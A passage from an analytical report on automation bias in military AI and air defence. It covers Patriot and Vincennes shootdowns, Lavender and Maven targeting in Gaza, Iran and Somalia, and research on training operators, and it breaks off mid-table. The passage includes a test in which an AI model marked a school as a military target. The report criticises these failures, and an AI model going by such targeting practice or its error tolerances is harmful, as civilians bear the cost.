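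An army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this judgement hindsight. The director seems to have believed that someone still had to decide whether to launch after the alert, when the order to get ready was itself that decision. That is a mistake about which mode the system was in. Being more sceptical about the track would have helped only if the director had also known how little time remained to act on that doubt.

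### How the army came to trust Patriot

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused damage. But the panel found that the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, whereas this war had nine missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition flights.

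The two wrong shots came in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But there were only 11 engagements, so 18% of them were wrong, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. As with face alerts, the two rates differ so much because real threats were rare. The panel also found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

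Hawley traces the problem to the origins of the automatic mode. Engineers adapted it from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft were at risk. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the army told crews not to use that mode. After crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the army came to rely on it while reducing crews' training and experience. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

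The Patriot's record in the 1991 Gulf War should have encouraged more caution. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes how a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers, because a timing error grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system for so long. Hawley also reports "close calls" with friendly aircraft in that war, and says he warned about the automatic mode in 1992. This is his own account of his foresight, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised the training.

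The army later added oversight and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before and that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civil and military aircraft, on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The Vincennes was near its route, fighting Iranian gunboats. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend, and Iranian F-14 fighters had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. Seven minutes after take-off, two missiles from the ship hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

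The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes.

| | What the system recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Rising steadily, to about 12,400 feet when the captain turned the firing key | Falling, with several recalling about 7,800 feet |
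| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Transponder | A code of a type used by both civil and military aircraft | Also a military code associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Type of aircraft | Not something the system could determine | An F-14 |

The official record doesn't support the claim by Kahn and colleagues, in their comparison of Patriot and Aegis for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Its data were consistent with an airliner, but included no label saying so for the crew to overrule.

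An operator first labelled the flight "unknown assumed enemy", following a standing order that applied to every aircraft coming from Iran. Another operator later labelled it an F-14 on the large display, so the captain's screen showed a mistake made by his own crew.

The F-14 report was probably based on a real signal from the wrong aircraft. The identification supervisor's equipment received transponder replies from a chosen distance, which he had to adjust by hand as an aircraft moved. He left the distance set near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship, and probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

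The reports of a descent are harder to explain. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", an extreme form of confirmation bias in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. *Machine Failing* favours a different explanation, that the crew had too much information and poor displays. The large screens couldn't show live altitude, and the consoles showed it as a number without indicating whether it was rising or falling. An engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued furiously for such an indicator in the 1970s, without success.

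A change of track number may have added to the confusion. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number another ship was using for it. Soon afterwards, a British ship used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. The investigation's timeline shows that someone on the Vincennes then called up 4474 for five seconds. The friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots. The speed reported for the airliner, 445 knots, was much closer to that than to the airliner's real speed. The match may be a coincidence, but it gives some support to the idea that some of the crew's false information about the airliner came from a different aircraft.

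### Whether the crew distrusted the machine

The captain of the Vincennes was watching the gunboats and relied on his air-warfare adviser. The adviser relied on reports from junior operators, although the console in front of him showed the correct altitude. He told investigators, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people." Kahn and colleagues present the case as bias against automation, the opposite of Patriot, but neither of these men, the crew members who mattered most, looked at the display and rejected it.

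He trusted his colleagues much as an officer affected by automation bias trusts a machine, and skipped the same kind of check. The crew also accepted a machine's output when it suggested a fighter. They believed one stray transponder reading but not the steady climb shown on their consoles. Selective adherence therefore describes their behaviour better than algorithm aversion.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The head of US Central Command thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs doubted that one more piece of information would have settled the matter, because the aircraft was still approaching and not answering warnings. On the nearby frigate Sides, two men thought the aircraft was an airliner,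 and the frigate's captain judged it no threat. But the aircraft wasn't heading for the Sides, so its crew had less reason to fear it.

The investigation found no negligence and concluded that the captain acted prudently on the information he had. Its report names him more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, according to *Machine Failing*, which argues that military inquiries tend to avoid examining the decisions of designers and procurement officials. The Pentagon's first public account repeated several of the crew's errors. It described the aircraft as diving outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

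### Approving a shot and vetoing one

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator approves the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator vetoes the engagement, so it will fire if the operator does nothing. Aegis has equivalent settings.

A veto works only if the operator can notice the alert, understand it and act before launch:

time left to check = time until launch − time to notice − time to understand − time to act

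Suppose a system will fire 40 seconds after an alert. An operator who takes 10 seconds to notice the alert, 20 to work out what it means and 5 to halt the launch has 5 seconds left. If a call to headquarters takes 30 seconds, the operator doesn't have time to make one, however doubtful the alert looks. Some systems, including Patriot, let an operator abort a missile in flight, which adds a little time.

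Operators can also be slow to carry out a decision. On the Vincennes, one operator pressed a button requesting radar guidance for the missiles more than 20 times before a colleague completed the authorisation. This fumbling delayed the launch because the ship's missiles needed human approval. If the system had been designed to fire unless a human vetoed it, similar fumbling with the veto would have allowed the launch.

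To compare the losses under each default, suppose a battery receives 100 alerts, 82 for missiles and 18 for friendly aircraft, roughly the proportions among Patriot's engagements in 2003. Suppose also that the crew can check 60% of alerts in time, that its completed checks are always right, and that every shot hits.

| | Missiles stopped | Missiles that get through | Friendly aircraft shot down |
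|---|---|---|---|
| Crew must approve | 49 | 33 | 0 |
| Crew can only veto | 82 | 0 | 7 |

Neither firing by default nor holding fire by default is always safer. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force required Patriot units to get its approval for every shot, even in self-defence. No more missiles needed to be stopped after that, but Hawley says the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for approval.

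The table also assumes that a crew required to approve each launch will hold fire if it runs out of time. If the crew fires instead, the outcome is the one in the second row, whatever the official mode. In the Tornado case, the British summary describes a crew deciding to launch but doesn't name the mode. Kahn and colleagues say a person confirmed the wrong target in some of the 2003 incidents. A crew trained to engage early and trust the system may use an approval button much as if the weapon were automatic.

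Kahn and colleagues contrast this with the navy's practice. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and training relied on rote drills. The navy assigned several sailors to identify each aircraft, and a 1991 Aegis training manual warned that identification equipment could malfunction. The manual was published three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it isn't evidence of what that crew had learned. It also required sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they got no correct reply, so a crew that distrusted its equipment could still shoot down an airliner.

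### Drones that finish an attack alone

Because of radio jamming, both sides in Ukraine have reason to build drones that can complete an attack without a link to the operator. In terminal guidance, a common arrangement, the operator chooses a target on live video and software steers the drone towards it for the last part of the flight. The operator can still make a biased choice, for example by mistaking a farm lorry for a military one because he expects a convoy. After the link is lost, his biases can't affect the attack any further, so if the software loses the lorry and follows a passing car, the mistake is a tracking error.

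Other weapons search for their own targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that militaries have for decades used weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions, including Harpy-class loitering munitions, which circle an area in search of a target. If such a weapon has no link to an operator, nobody can accept or reject a target it identifies. Automation bias can still affect the decision to launch if the person launching the weapon trusts its recognition software too much, but it can't explain why the weapon selected one vehicle over another.

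The important human decisions then come earlier, when people choose what kinds of object the weapon may attack, where and for how long. Bias can affect these decisions too. A planner who expects an enemy column may define "military vehicle" too broadly or assume that civilians have left the area. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service.

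Suppose a drone's software attacks 90% of the military lorries it encounters and 10% of the civilian ones. In an area with 40 military lorries and ten civilian ones, about 97% of the lorries it attacked would be military. On a road with four military lorries and 200 civilian ones, only about 15% would be. The software is the same in both places, so if a planner mistook the road for the first area, most of the additional errors would result from that mistake, made before the drone took off.

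Both air-defence cases involved early decisions of this kind. Engineers set Patriot's criteria broadly enough to include a descending Tornado, and commanders in the Gulf told crews to presume that every aircraft from Iran was an enemy. After the Vincennes shootdown in 1988, the head of US Central Command ordered that rule corrected. The Vincennes crew could question the label, and one officer called out that the aircraft might be an airliner, but a drone searching on its own has nobody on board to do this.

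Analysts could reject Maven's recognition errors in Ukraine, but a drone attacking without a link to its operators would act on its errors before anyone could reject them. Maven's results there can't be used to estimate how often attack drones hit the wrong thing, because drones use different software and see targets from much closer. Misidentifications are also hard to count, because a drone that has lost its link can't send back video of its final approach. Unless another drone is watching or someone inspects the wreckage, its operators may record a hit without learning what it struck.

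## Errors in AI-assisted target lists in Gaza, Iran and Somalia

Officers who approve strikes from a list of buildings or people usually have no deadline except the one their commanders set, whereas a Patriot crew may be facing an incoming missile. An officer who approves a wrong target may have trusted the software too much, or may have followed orders that left no way to find the mistake.

### Lavender and the Gospel

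Israel's military used at least two AI targeting systems in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. One of them, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the military used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine had since produced 100 in one day.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, published an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 10% were wrong, and commanders accepted that error rate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds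 on each name before approving a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must examine each target independently. Israeli legal writers have since described a "target room" where legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise suggested targets before a commander decides.

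That description differs from the account of one officer taking 20 seconds, but both could be accurate. Abraham's sources were talking about junior militants in the first weeks of the war, and an army could examine a headquarters building in a target room while approving low-ranking men much faster. The denial and the testimony also partly agree, because a database that combines phone records, addresses and contacts can produce a ranked list of suspects whether or not its owner calls it a prediction. They conflict mainly over how officers checked the names, and the military has published no records that would settle this.

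### What 20 seconds can check

At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Officers may not have reviewed every name, so the actual time at this pace could have been shorter.

| Time spent on each name | Total for 37,000 names | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 26 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | 385 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 2,313 |

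A team of 100 analysts could finish checking the list in about two hours at 20 seconds a name, or in about 23 working days at half an hour a name. The longer checks would be a lot of work in the middle of a war but possible for a large army, so someone chose not to do them.

If 10% of Lavender's marks were wrong, the list included about 3,700 people who weren't militants. If one in ten of those was a woman, an officer who checked only the person's sex, without error, would remove 370 names and leave 3,330 wrong ones. The share of wrong names would fall from 10% to 9.1%. An officer who distrusted Lavender would get the same result from the same check.

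Automation bias therefore can't explain much of what Abraham's sources described. It could explain why an officer with time and access to the raw intelligence didn't open it, but not why commanders asked for so little checking. The Israeli personnel in the survey experiment described earlier were, if anything, wary of intelligence from AI, which is another reason to examine the commanders' instructions before blaming trust in AI.

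### What commanders decided

Commanders decided how many names the list contained. Abraham's sources said the number changed constantly, depending on the threshold officers set for counting someone as a Hamas operative. The list's average error rate is a poor guide to the error rate among names added when the threshold is lowered. Suppose a strict threshold marks 20,000 people, 5% of them (1,000) wrongly. Lowering it to reach 37,000 people raises the overall error rate to 10%, or 3,700 people wrongly marked. Of the 17,000 people added, 2,700 are wrongly marked, or about 16%. A commander who assumes a 10% risk of error for each added name underestimates that risk by more than a third.

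The error rate depends on who counts as a militant as well as on the threshold. One source told Abraham that the developers had trained Lavender partly on data about employees of the Hamas-run security ministry, whom the source didn't regard as militants. If the people checking the sample counted such employees as correct matches, the true error rate was above 10%.

According to Abraham, commanders also allowed a strike to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians when the target was a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 when it was a senior militant commander. In December 2024, The New York Times independently reported an order from the first day of the war that let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians per strike. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its forces had followed the law.

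These limits could cause far more civilian deaths than the identification errors, and even eliminating automation bias would not prevent most of the deaths they permit. Suppose officers approve 100 strikes on supposed junior militants, ten of whom are innocent, and each strike kills 15 bystanders, the lower limit that Abraham reported. The strikes would kill 1,510 civilians. A reviewer who caught all ten mistakes and cancelled those strikes would save 160 people, the ten men and the 150 bystanders around them. The other 1,350 would still die in strikes on correctly identified militants. Real strikes often killed fewer people than the limit, so these figures are not estimates of actual deaths.

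### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian officials put the toll above 175. The newspaper's account, from September 2026, relies on unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who said small failures had accumulated.

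| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2017 | New walls and entrances separate the school from a Revolutionary Guard compound whose land it had shared |
| 2018 | A satellite image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings |
| 2019 | A US analyst notices changes at the site and records them in a system with no link to the main targeting database |
| Before the war | The Pentagon cuts its civilian-harm teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team falls from ten people to one |
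| Late February 2026 | The site, still classified as a military facility, goes into Maven and comes out as a recommended first-day target |
| 28 February 2026 | US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, including the school |

At first it was unclear whether anyone had meant to hit the school building. One person told The Washington Post in March, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the missile might have been meant for an arms depot in the same area. Another recalled confusion over why the school was on the target list, which implies that it was on the list. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* (2026) describes damage to a clinic and other buildings nearby, which is also evidence against a stray missile. The wider damage is what one would expect if planners still treated the whole area as a base.

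Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the inquiry was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. The base may explain why planners were interested in the area, but not why they aimed at a building with a playground and its own entrance.

### How target volume squeezes review

Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, which includes checking that each one serves the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of that work in several minutes, according to officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. The White House had demanded an overwhelming opening strike, so staff used the time saved to add more targets rather than check them for longer.

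Central Command cut its team of civilian-harm specialists from ten people to one just before the number of targets rose. If ten specialists divided 1,000 proposed targets among themselves over five eight-hour days, they could spend 24 minutes on each, which is enough to compare an old satellite picture with a new one and search for the address. One specialist working alone could spend 2.4 minutes on each.

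Nobody from that team looked at Minab. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning. Its reviews had become routine in recent years but weren't mandatory. The officials couldn't be sure that a review would have raised doubts about the school. An extra reviewer who saw only the database entry would have had no reason to object.

Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the Iran war had largely worked as programmed, but that the people overseeing them may have been unable to keep up. Those people had 1,000 targets to approve and could have fallen behind whether or not they trusted the systems.

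### Why the missing warning would be an omission error

The inquiry's most direct evidence of automation bias is that, according to the officials, some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. Maven didn't flag the school. If they took the lack of a warning to mean that the entry was current, and so didn't check it, they made an omission error.

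A lack of warnings is reassuring only if the system would have warned of a problem. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets are out of date. If staff believe Maven flags nine in ten such entries, and it flags none, they will think only about two out-of-date targets remain. But if the software doesn't check for old data, all 20 remain. Staff who believed it did would have misunderstood what the system does, even if they judged accurately how well it recognised tanks.

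Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has the main responsibility for the data, but said that users of such tools often develop expectations that differ from the contract. Palantir addressed the charge that Maven malfunctioned but not the charge that people misunderstood it, a misunderstanding that training or a plain notice on the screen might have prevented.

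An omission error also requires evidence that the staff could have found. The 2019 note probably doesn't count, because it was in a system that didn't feed the database they used. But the physical changes were visible in commercial satellite images, and *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) mentions archived copies of the school's own website. United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, a failure that "went beyond negligence". They found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

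Automation bias describes only the people who relied on the absence of a warning from Maven. An analyst who knew the entry might be old but had no time to look for newer pictures wasn't showing automation bias. Staff may also have made a commission error, since they acted on Maven's output, which included the school as a recommended target. Both errors came from the old classification, and a person checking the site's current use would have caught them.

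### Two accounts of who was to blame

In March, before most of these details emerged, people alone seemed to be at fault. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. They blamed the analysts who study satellite photographs and build target lists years before a war. They said these analysts had missed changes in the photographs and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Early internal findings reported by The New York Times also pointed to outdated data rather than the technology, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law.

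The September account adds overreliance on AI to the list of causes without withdrawing the earlier ones. The March account is probably right that people made the original mistake by leaving an old label in the database. The later officials were explaining why nobody caught that mistake in the last days before the strike, when staff might have relied on software for a check it didn't perform. Failing to catch the mistake was a separate error, and the old label doesn't excuse it.

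The later account deserves more weight regarding the final days because it comes from officials in the inquiry. But those officials were anonymous, disclosed only part of what they knew, and spoke of "some" personnel, so outsiders can't tell whether the people who handled the Minab entry were among those personnel. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school.

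The full report could contain the answer, but the Pentagon had still not released it by late November 2026. In July, more than two dozen senators asked to receive the findings within a week. That month CNN reported a delay to an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had still not given the causes of the strike. The officials say the report has been nearly complete for months.

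### Whether AI could have caught the mistake

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error and might have prevented it. A closer look at the satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings. His sources said that if reviewers had noticed something odd, they would normally have sent the site for computer-vision analysis, which compares images over time. It is unclear whether anyone did so. The military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, but this one had been on file for years. Maven's 60% accuracy at recognising objects, which Air Force Times repeats in its coverage of the strike, may therefore be irrelevant to this error.

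A test published in November 2026 gives mixed support to Albergotti's argument. Vals, an American company that evaluates AI, gave models public satellite photographs of the site from 2024 and 2025, which show a wall between the school and the compound. It asked each model to mark military targets with coordinates or boxes, sometimes no more than three, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 ordinary trials. OpenAI's models never marked it in response to an ordinary request, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*.

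So some AI models would have repeated the mistake and others might have avoided it. Anthropic replied that the test measures image recognition, not how a model performs in a real operation, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. That objection is fair, and it limits what the test can show about Minab. The wording of the prompt also matters, because a request to mark military targets implies that the picture contains some, much as a leading question invites a sycophantic answer. A model might do much better if asked to list everything that had changed since 2013, or to search for a civilian use of the address, than if asked to mark targets. Vals also didn't test whether a model would find the school's website.

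After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many it missed or how often it raised a false alarm, but even a mediocre checker could be useful. If 20 of 1,000 targets were out of date, and the software flagged 80% of those and 5% of the rest, it would flag 16 outdated targets and 49 current ones. At half an hour per target, ten analysts could check all 65 in just over three hours, while checking the entire list would take them 50 hours.

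False alarms do little harm here, because a second look at a valid target only delays a strike. The danger is the four bad targets among the 935 that the software doesn't flag. If staff treat those 935 as checked, they will make the error that the Central Command officials described, this time with a system that does look for stale data. Leaving four bad targets on the list is still far better than leaving 20, as long as commanders don't approve a longer list because the process seems safer.

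AI also can't use a note it hasn't been given. According to The Decoder, the overlooked analyst's note and the unconnected systems were the two central failures investigators found. Connecting those systems might have shown a targeting officer the 2019 warning without any AI.

### How AI narrows what a commander sees

Automation bias usually involves a person accepting a recommendation when they could have chosen something else. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that AI can cause harm earlier, by filtering out options before the commander sees them. In his example, a commander whose aircraft are low on fuel sees a single building highlighted on a screen. The software has already discarded the alternatives, so he can only approve or refuse that target. Talbert says this isn't automation bias, because the commander hasn't underweighted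 any option he can see.

The distinction is useful but depends on a narrow definition of automation bias. If the term includes relying on a machine to show everything relevant, then a commander who could have asked for other options, but didn't because the screen showed only one, has made an omission error. If the system gave him no practical way to ask, the fault lies with whoever designed the process. Training officers to be more sceptical might help in the first case but would do very little in the second.

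Suppose a missile launcher is parked beside a school. A commander could strike it at once, wait until the children have gone home, or block the road and attack it elsewhere. Maven compares options on measures such as time to strike and fuel, so an immediate strike will usually look best, and waiting may never appear as an option. Even an unbiased commander with excellent judgement would choose badly if his screen compared only three aircraft that could all attack immediately.

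Talbert supports his argument mainly with an exercise in which he played on the enemy side. An AI system watching hotel cameras missed a man who left by a side door in a simple disguise with his head down. The system ranked that camera's footage below more confident matches, so nobody looked at it until another sensor suggested that he had gone. An analyst then rewound the video and recognised his uneven walk. Talbert offers this as an illustration rather than proof. The footage was still available when someone thought to look, which partly answers his worry.

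He doesn't compare AI with the staff officers it replaces, who also narrow the options. A general has always seen only the few targets that his staff bring him, and the school at Minab was on a list that people had built before Maven existed. AI probably makes the problem worse when every unit uses the same ranking, because two human staffs might leave out different options. But it could also widen the choice if developers made it show a delayed strike or a competing explanation beside its first suggestion. Nobody has a good measurement yet of which happens more often.

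The reporting on Minab suggests a cause of narrowing that Talbert misses by focusing on software. The civilian-harm teams' work included developing lower-risk ways to carry out a strike. When the Pentagon cut those teams and left the remaining staff out of the planning, it removed people who would have added options to the list. Commanders would then have seen fewer alternatives even if they had planned the war without software.

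### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, tried to find out whether AI makes wrongful strikes more or less common, which a single disaster can't show. It studied Somalia, where US special forces began using Maven's image recognition in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The figures below appear in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from the other figures.

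| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, the 153 strikes after Maven would have killed about 60. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher average toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly nine of 64 before Maven to 31 of 153 afterwards, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

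The rules for strikes changed at almost the same time as the software. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, US forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed those requirements, let more junior commanders approve strikes and used more private contractors. Each of these changes could have increased the number of strikes or the harm they caused, even without AI.

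Over the longer term, policy seems to have affected the number of US strikes in Somalia more than software did. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in Barack Obama's eight years as president, 219 in Trump's first four and 51 in Joe Biden's four. Strikes fell by about three-quarters under Biden, although the US military was using Maven far more widely by then, and rose again when Trump returned. Better target-finding may still make a permissive policy easier to carry out.

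The comparison also can't separate strikes that used Maven from strikes that didn't, because the Pentagon keeps that information secret. If the special operations troops who disconnected the first version left it off for long, some of the strikes counted as "after" Maven used no more AI than the earlier ones.

The number of civilians killed in Somalia is also uncertain. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that the US command for Africa admitted to two civilian deaths there in February 2020, while Airwars counted between 71 and 139 since 2007. The newer count has a minimum of 104 for only the four years around Maven's arrival, which is more than the earlier minimum of 71 for the whole period, so the two counts must differ in which reports they include or how they treat them. Better reporting of deaths in later years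 could also make the strikes seem to have become more harmful when they hadn't.

Shabibi acknowledges the other causes, and the figures support his narrower claim that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm. They don't show that Maven increased harm either, but the headline of the story in The Intercept suggests that it did by mentioning the arrival of AI alongside the rise in deaths.

One case he describes shows why more accurate detection might not protect civilians. During the 2019 raid in Syria against Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor who lost an arm, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results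 of a second review.

If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misidentified who was in it. Without Maven, they might never have seen the three men. Because a count of correct detections would include this case as a success, anyone analyzing harm needs to know which strikes began with a machine's detection and what investigators later learned about the dead.

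## What reduces bias in individual analysts and operators

Training could not have helped an officer in Gaza weigh intelligence that he had no time to open. But some of the people in the cases above could have checked. The Reno officer who arrested a man on a face match had the man's driving licence, and the Central Command staff who expected Maven to flag old data could have asked whether it did. Researchers have tested many ways to help such people check more and defer less. Most of the tests used students or online workers, and many counted only one of the two mistakes that matter.

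### Why both kinds of mistake count

A remedy that makes people doubt a machine can lead them to reject its right advice as well as its wrong advice. Suppose software sends an officer 1,000 alerts that each label a vehicle as a missile launcher, and 950 are right. After a course in scepticism, the officer may reject some of the 950 right alerts as well as some of the 50 wrong ones.

| | Before the course | After the course |
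|---|---|---|
| Wrong alerts followed, out of 50 | 30 | 15 |
| Right alerts rejected, out of 950 | 19 | 95 |
| All mistakes | 49 | 110 |

The course halves commission errors but more than doubles total errors. It prevents 15 strikes on lorries but lets 76 more launchers escape, so it is worthwhile only if striking a lorry is more than about five times as bad as missing a launcher. A commander might well think it is, but needs to see both numbers to decide.

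The same course would look much better with worse software. If only 500 of the 1,000 alerts were right, and the officer followed and rejected them at the same rates as before, the total would fall from 310 mistakes to 200. In general, the gain per piece of advice is:

gain = *w* × *d* × *c* − (1 − *w*) × *r*

Here *w* is the share of advice that is wrong, *d* is the drop in how often people follow wrong advice, *r* is the rise in how often they reject right advice, and *c* is how many times worse it is to follow wrong advice than to reject right advice.

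Researchers can measure over-reliance and under-reliance only if they know what people thought before they saw the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts disagreements between a person and an AI into four groups. When the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, keeping the first answer is correct self-reliance and changing it is over-reliance. When the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, changing the answer is correct reliance on the AI and keeping it is incorrect self-reliance. The paper leaves out cases where the two agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. Including such cases probably inflated the West Point study's figure for algorithm aversion.

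### Practice with system failures

Telling people that a system can fail has less effect than letting them see it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students ran a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it miss two of ten faults during training.

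In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had practised with misses, 18% overlooked that fault, compared with 80% of the others. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 18% and 22%. One real miss apparently had much the same effect as practising with misses, but for an air-defence crew that first miss might be fatal.

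Practice with misses did not protect the students against wrong advice. At the last fault the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with no real difference between the groups. A fifth of those who made this mistake had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, practice with false diagnoses made people check diagnoses more closely but didn't make them watch the system more closely when no alarm sounded. Training therefore has to include each kind of failure that operators may meet. A police officer who has practised only with false face alerts may be no better at spotting a wanted man whom the cameras missed.

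The students who had practised with misses looked up about a third more readings per minute while the aid reported nothing wrong. This took more attention, but was probably worthwhile here. However, the groups had only about a dozen students each, and the published results don't report how often students rejected correct diagnoses. Too many planted failures could produce the cry-wolf effect. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that failures changed people's behaviour more than reliable operation did, so a trainer may need to plant only a few.

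Airport X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags, partly to keep screeners alert and partly to measure what they miss. A police force could run a similar test by sending volunteers past its cameras, some on the watchlist and some who look like people on it, and counting the missed matches and false matches.

### Teaching people about bias

A short lesson about automation bias also seems to help, but only with commission errors. In a second experiment with the flight simulator described earlier, Skitka split 144 students into three groups. She told the first group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and the second that they must. She also told the third group to check, and taught them about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

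| Instructions | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 |
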